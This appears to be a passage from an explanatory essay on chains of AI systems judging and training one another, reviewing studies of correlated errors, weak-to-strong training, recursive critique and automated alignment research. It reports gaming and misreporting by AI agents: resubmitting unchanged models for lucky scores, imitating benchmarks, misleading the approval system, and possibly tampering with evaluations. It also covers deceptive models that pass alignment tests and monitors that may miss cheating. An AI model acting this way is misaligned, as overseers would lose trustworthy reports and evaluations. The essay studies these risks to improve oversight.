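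When a question has several possible answers, two mistaken judges form a majority only if they choose the same wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

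Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The measure is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy would predict, and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, later links in a chain will have judges that are less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

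Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent verdict.

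### Errors that are already in every copy

According to one critique of iterated amplification, the method will probably fail even if voting removes every error a well-meaning agent can recognise. Voting misses a small error that no agent recognises, and the thousands of copies that make up the next group inherit it. Each copy may express the error differently, and the next model learns from all of them. Voting then keeps each model close to its slightly distorted predecessor rather than to what people originally wanted.

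Such errors can arise because a model has no access to the reasons behind people's decisions. A staff member might mark down a tax answer because she remembers a recent court ruling, while model 1 infers that the answer was too long. Three copies of model 1 would then all rate long answers as bad, and their unanimous verdict would look like strong evidence. For this kind of flaw, the shared part c is close to 100%.

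The critique is too pessimistic if later models can spot errors that their predecessors missed, as the strong models of Burns and colleagues sometimes did. But it does show that redundancy has to begin before a model is copied, because the copies share any flaw the model already had and voting among them won't remove it. Developers would need several separately trained versions of model 1, scored by different staff and each with its own successors, and would need to compare these lines at every link. If a single model 1 scored the answers of three versions of model 2, its mistakes could reach all three.

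Using different base models should make the lines more independent, though perhaps not by much. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different developers, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. A developer who wants independent judges would do better to measure how much their errors overlap than to rely on their coming from different companies. By Kohli's formula, halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the value of nine judges to about 3.5 votes.

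Diversity may also help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy. Sometimes it learned things from the supervisor that training on correct answers had not taught it. The researchers could not make models less alike without also changing their abilities, so they could not show that the difference itself caused the improvement.

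People are another source of independent judgement. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though the comparison is biased towards people because human majorities also defined the correct answers. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that groups combining people and AI did best. In the illustration, if 30% of failures are shared, the error triples at each link however many models vote. If people catch more than two thirds of those shared failures, an error that starts small enough shrinks instead. That would be hard if the models learned their blind spots from the people who check them.

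Developers can also require more than a majority. Approving a flawed successor is usually worse than rejecting a sound one, and Li and Hai found that setting the required number of votes according to how harmful each type of mistake is reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for correlations brought the reduction to about 16%. But a stricter rule does little to catch a fault that every judge misses.

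Disagreement can show where human review is most needed. Kohli's panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where its members disagreed. People reviewing all of these would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items, and would still have missed 29 errors on which all nine models agreed.

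## What experiments with chains of AI systems have found

Most experiments in which one AI system trains or judges another have a single link. A few pass labels or critiques along three or more links, nearly always on tasks with known answers, such as chess puzzles and exam questions. Researchers can then measure the error at every link against those answers. Developers would lack such answers for much of the work that makes a chain worth building.

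### Passing labels to larger and larger models

In their weak-to-strong experiments of 2023, Burns and colleagues also trained a copy of each larger model (the student) on correct answers instead of its weak supervisor's labels. This gave the highest score the student could have reached (the ceiling). Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

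The share is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and initially training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer (reward modelling), where they usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging for chains, because a grader's job is to predict what people would prefer.

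Burns and colleagues tested a chain of three links by passing the labels through two intermediate models. The chain clearly helped in chess, where accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off as it did when the smallest model supervised every student directly. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Chess was also the only setting where students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap between supervisor and student when that gap was wider, so it had the most to gain from smaller steps.

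These shares fit the linear error model. Suppose each student recovers a share p of the gap, and each model's ceiling is r points above the previous model's. If the shortfall is how far a model scores below its own ceiling, then

next shortfall = (1 − p) × (inherited shortfall + r).

The gain is 1 − p, and the fresh error is (1 − p)r. With p = 50% and r = 10, a chain that starts with no shortfall is 5 points short after one link, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, and levels off at 10. With p = 10% and the same r, the shortfall is 24 points after three links and would level off at 90.

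A single step of 30 points would leave a shortfall of 15 points if it recovered half the gap (p = 50%), or 27 points if it recovered a tenth (p = 10%). If p stays the same, a chain leaves a smaller shortfall than a single step because its last supervisor is better than its first. At p = 10%, however, the advantage is under 3 points, which a preliminary test of reward modelling could easily miss.

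The gain depends partly on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies. Larger students copied fewer, and adding a training term that rewarded confidence in the student's own predictions reduced copying further. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Without it, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that point requires correct answers to check against.

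Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be too easy, because the models' initial training text already contained many examples of people doing these tasks well. Such text will not contain examples of superhuman work.

Later results for a single link are mixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that open models consistently outperformed their supervisors on 21 language datasets, but its attempts at strong-to-strong training generally did not help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model, a student trained on weak labels need not approach the right answers, however many labels it gets. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

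Intermediate models may also make deception harder. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) compared direct supervision of Mistral-7B with two-link chains and found that deception scores were consistently lower with an intermediate model, though the reduction was only partial. A likely reason is that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weakest model's does not, which leaves fewer cases in which the strong model can deceive its supervisor.

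*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for longer chains. The researchers built a chain of at least four links from Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters and ending at 14 billion, and tested every student on unseen chess puzzles. In one version, a small extra network used the supervisor's internal activity to estimate whether each label was correct, and kept the labels it rated most reliable. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved by students of three sizes.

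| Source of training labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The smallest model solved only 6.9% of the puzzles on its own. Even without filtering, the chain did slightly better than direct supervision, so errors did not build up enough to cancel the benefit of better supervisors. With filtering, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 to 4.1 points as the students got larger.

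Filtered labels beat correct answers mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the smallest model's labels but used the dataset's answers, the largest student still scored 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which helped some of the smaller students but does not explain the largest one's gain. The largest student scored only 35.9% when trained on unfiltered labels for equally easy puzzles, less than the 38.1% it reached with randomly chosen puzzles.

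The filter also adds a standard from outside the chain, because it learns from puzzles with known answers. Filters worked well on new datasets in a familiar format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. If later systems in a chain do new kinds of work, training their filters would require new answers, which people may not be able to supply.

### Critiques of critiques

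*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions to test whether people can judge an argument about an answer even if they cannot judge the answer itself. A first-level critic sees two answers, explains what is right or wrong with them and gives a verdict. A second-level critic also sees two of these critiques, and a third-level critic sees two second-level critiques as well. The critics do not train any system, but errors can pass up through the three levels, and the exams' answer keys provide an outside check on the verdicts.

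The 32 participants were graduates. In some tests they judged one another's work, and in others they judged answers and critiques from a Qwen2.5 model that was better at the questions than they were. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

| Whose work people judged | Answering alone | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
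| People, maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 7B, maths | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 72B, maths | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 7B, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 72B, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level when people judged people, but it fell at the third level in three of the four tests where they judged AI. The drops were only one to three questions on a 64-question test, so they are weak evidence that deeper critiques do harm, though they do suggest that the large gains come early.

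Part of the improvement comes from extra effort, since a third-level critique builds on six earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared these critiques with a vote among seven people who had answered alone. In maths, the vote scored 85.9%, which closed about 70% of the gap between one person's accuracy and that of the third-level critics.

People also improved accuracy less at higher levels. At the first level, people critiquing the smaller model's English answers were 7 points more accurate than those answers. At the third level, people were slightly less accurate than the second-level critiques they were judging, so a developer would have done about as well to accept the model's verdict.

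Models that critiqued their own work gained much less than people did. Across a range of models and tasks, critiques at any level rarely beat the original answers. On hard maths problems, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters improved from 31.7% to 34.6% at the first level of critique, and only to 35.9% by the third.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether the two pieces of work being judged were right. The Qwen model's first-level verdict was right 98.4% of the time when both were right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. When only one was right, the model chose correctly in 55.5% of cases at the first level and 52.3% at the third, which is close to guessing. Gemma 2 sometimes reached the right verdict when both answers were wrong, but its success rate fell from 13.6% at the first level to 2.7% at the third, so extra levels made it less likely to correct a shared error.

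### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model repeatedly scores its own answers and trains on those scores, without outside feedback. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof treats each round as a contraction, but the quantity that contracts reflects the model's internal consistency and the stability of its alignment, so convergence alone does not show that the model will behave as people want. Africa and Mani's experiments with consistency training showed that a model can become more consistent and more sycophantic at the same time.

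It can be useful for a chain to lose the influence of its starting point. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gave models examples with random or invalid labels, had them label data themselves, and repeated the process. Their performance improved over the rounds and became comparable to that of models given a few correct examples. The models probably already knew how to do the tasks, so the pull toward their prior assumptions helped.

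Over more cycles, a system's own scores can become misleading. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which AI reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another study, one system set tasks and a second solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Other studies found early gains that later reversed. Researchers noticed these problems because they had a measure that the system did not control.

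Some systems have improved on outside tests over many cycles. An agent that edited its own code 15 times went from solving 17% of 50 programming tasks to a peak of 53%. But Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure have focused more on capability than on whether the systems keep their behavioural limits and people can still intervene. Fifteen edits to an agent's code are also hard to compare with two rounds of training a model, so there is no common estimate of how much error each link in a chain adds.

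*SAHOO* (2026) tried to measure drift directly. It ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through three cycles of self-improvement on programming, truthfulness and mathematics, and used people's judgements of drift to calibrate an automatic measure. Those judgements give the measure an outside standard, but thresholds set from three early cycles could miss kinds of drift that appear later.

Computer simulations can cover many more generations than training experiments. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulated populations in which models that scored better on alignment tests were more likely to pass on their traits. Most testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Only combining steadily better evaluators with adaptive tests significantly raised both test scores and true value while reducing deception.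 The simulated models are far simpler than real ones, so the results illustrate how selection can go wrong but not how often it would. They are still evidence against relying on a fixed set of tests over many generations.

### One AI system aligning a stronger one

The closest experiment to one leading model steering another comes from Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study of automated researchers. In the main study, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

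Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agent was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions had become significantly worse.

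Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the failures in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several conversation turns. For seven failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. However, the agents could revise their methods and took the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not test their ideas.

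Results depended heavily on how many benchmarks the agents optimised for. When they used only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, so on one of them it did worse than the untrained model. Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually stopped bringing safer behaviour. In an audit for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the agents' top-ranked method scored 5.7, and a method from the middle of their ranking scored 5.4.

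A week-long experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters showed how much the choice of measure matters. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100 for overall safety. Another scored 48.0, but partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check for it, which 69 of the 73 rejected methods failed. Without the check, the agents' search would have selected a much less useful model that looked much safer.

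Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training related to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

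This is an impressive result for so little data, but the 65% probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit. The capability gap was also small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in a chain would probably undergo.

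The newly trained Opus model did not go on to train a successor, so the experiment cannot show whether errors would shrink or grow over several generations. People also chose the failures, the audit and the grounds for rejection. If every later generation faced the same audit, errors it detects should not build up much, because each system would be aiming at a fixed standard rather than at its predecessor. Errors it misses could still pass from one system to the next. AI models also conduct and score the audit's conversations, so the standard may share some of their blind spots.

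The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor, followed by a closer review, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the system that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a best method. The true rate may be higher because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

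Chen and colleagues expect cheating to become more serious if a future AI system doing research pursues a high score more strongly. Such a system might tamper with the evaluation or report only its best runs. The agents they tested did not try hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues suggest testing monitoring methods on deliberately misaligned systems and training the agents to be easier to monitor.

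They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. Studying a failure that appears only after days of independent work would require much longer experiments, while feedback on capability might still arrive quickly. In a chain, developers would then have to either wait for the safety results or let the next system start work before the results arrive.

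The remaining problem is failures that have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to measure. Agents cannot optimise against a failure nobody has described. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which failures will appear in the next one. Its predictions could help developers decide where to look, but the model would have few generations to learn from and would probably be least reliable for failures unlike any seen before.
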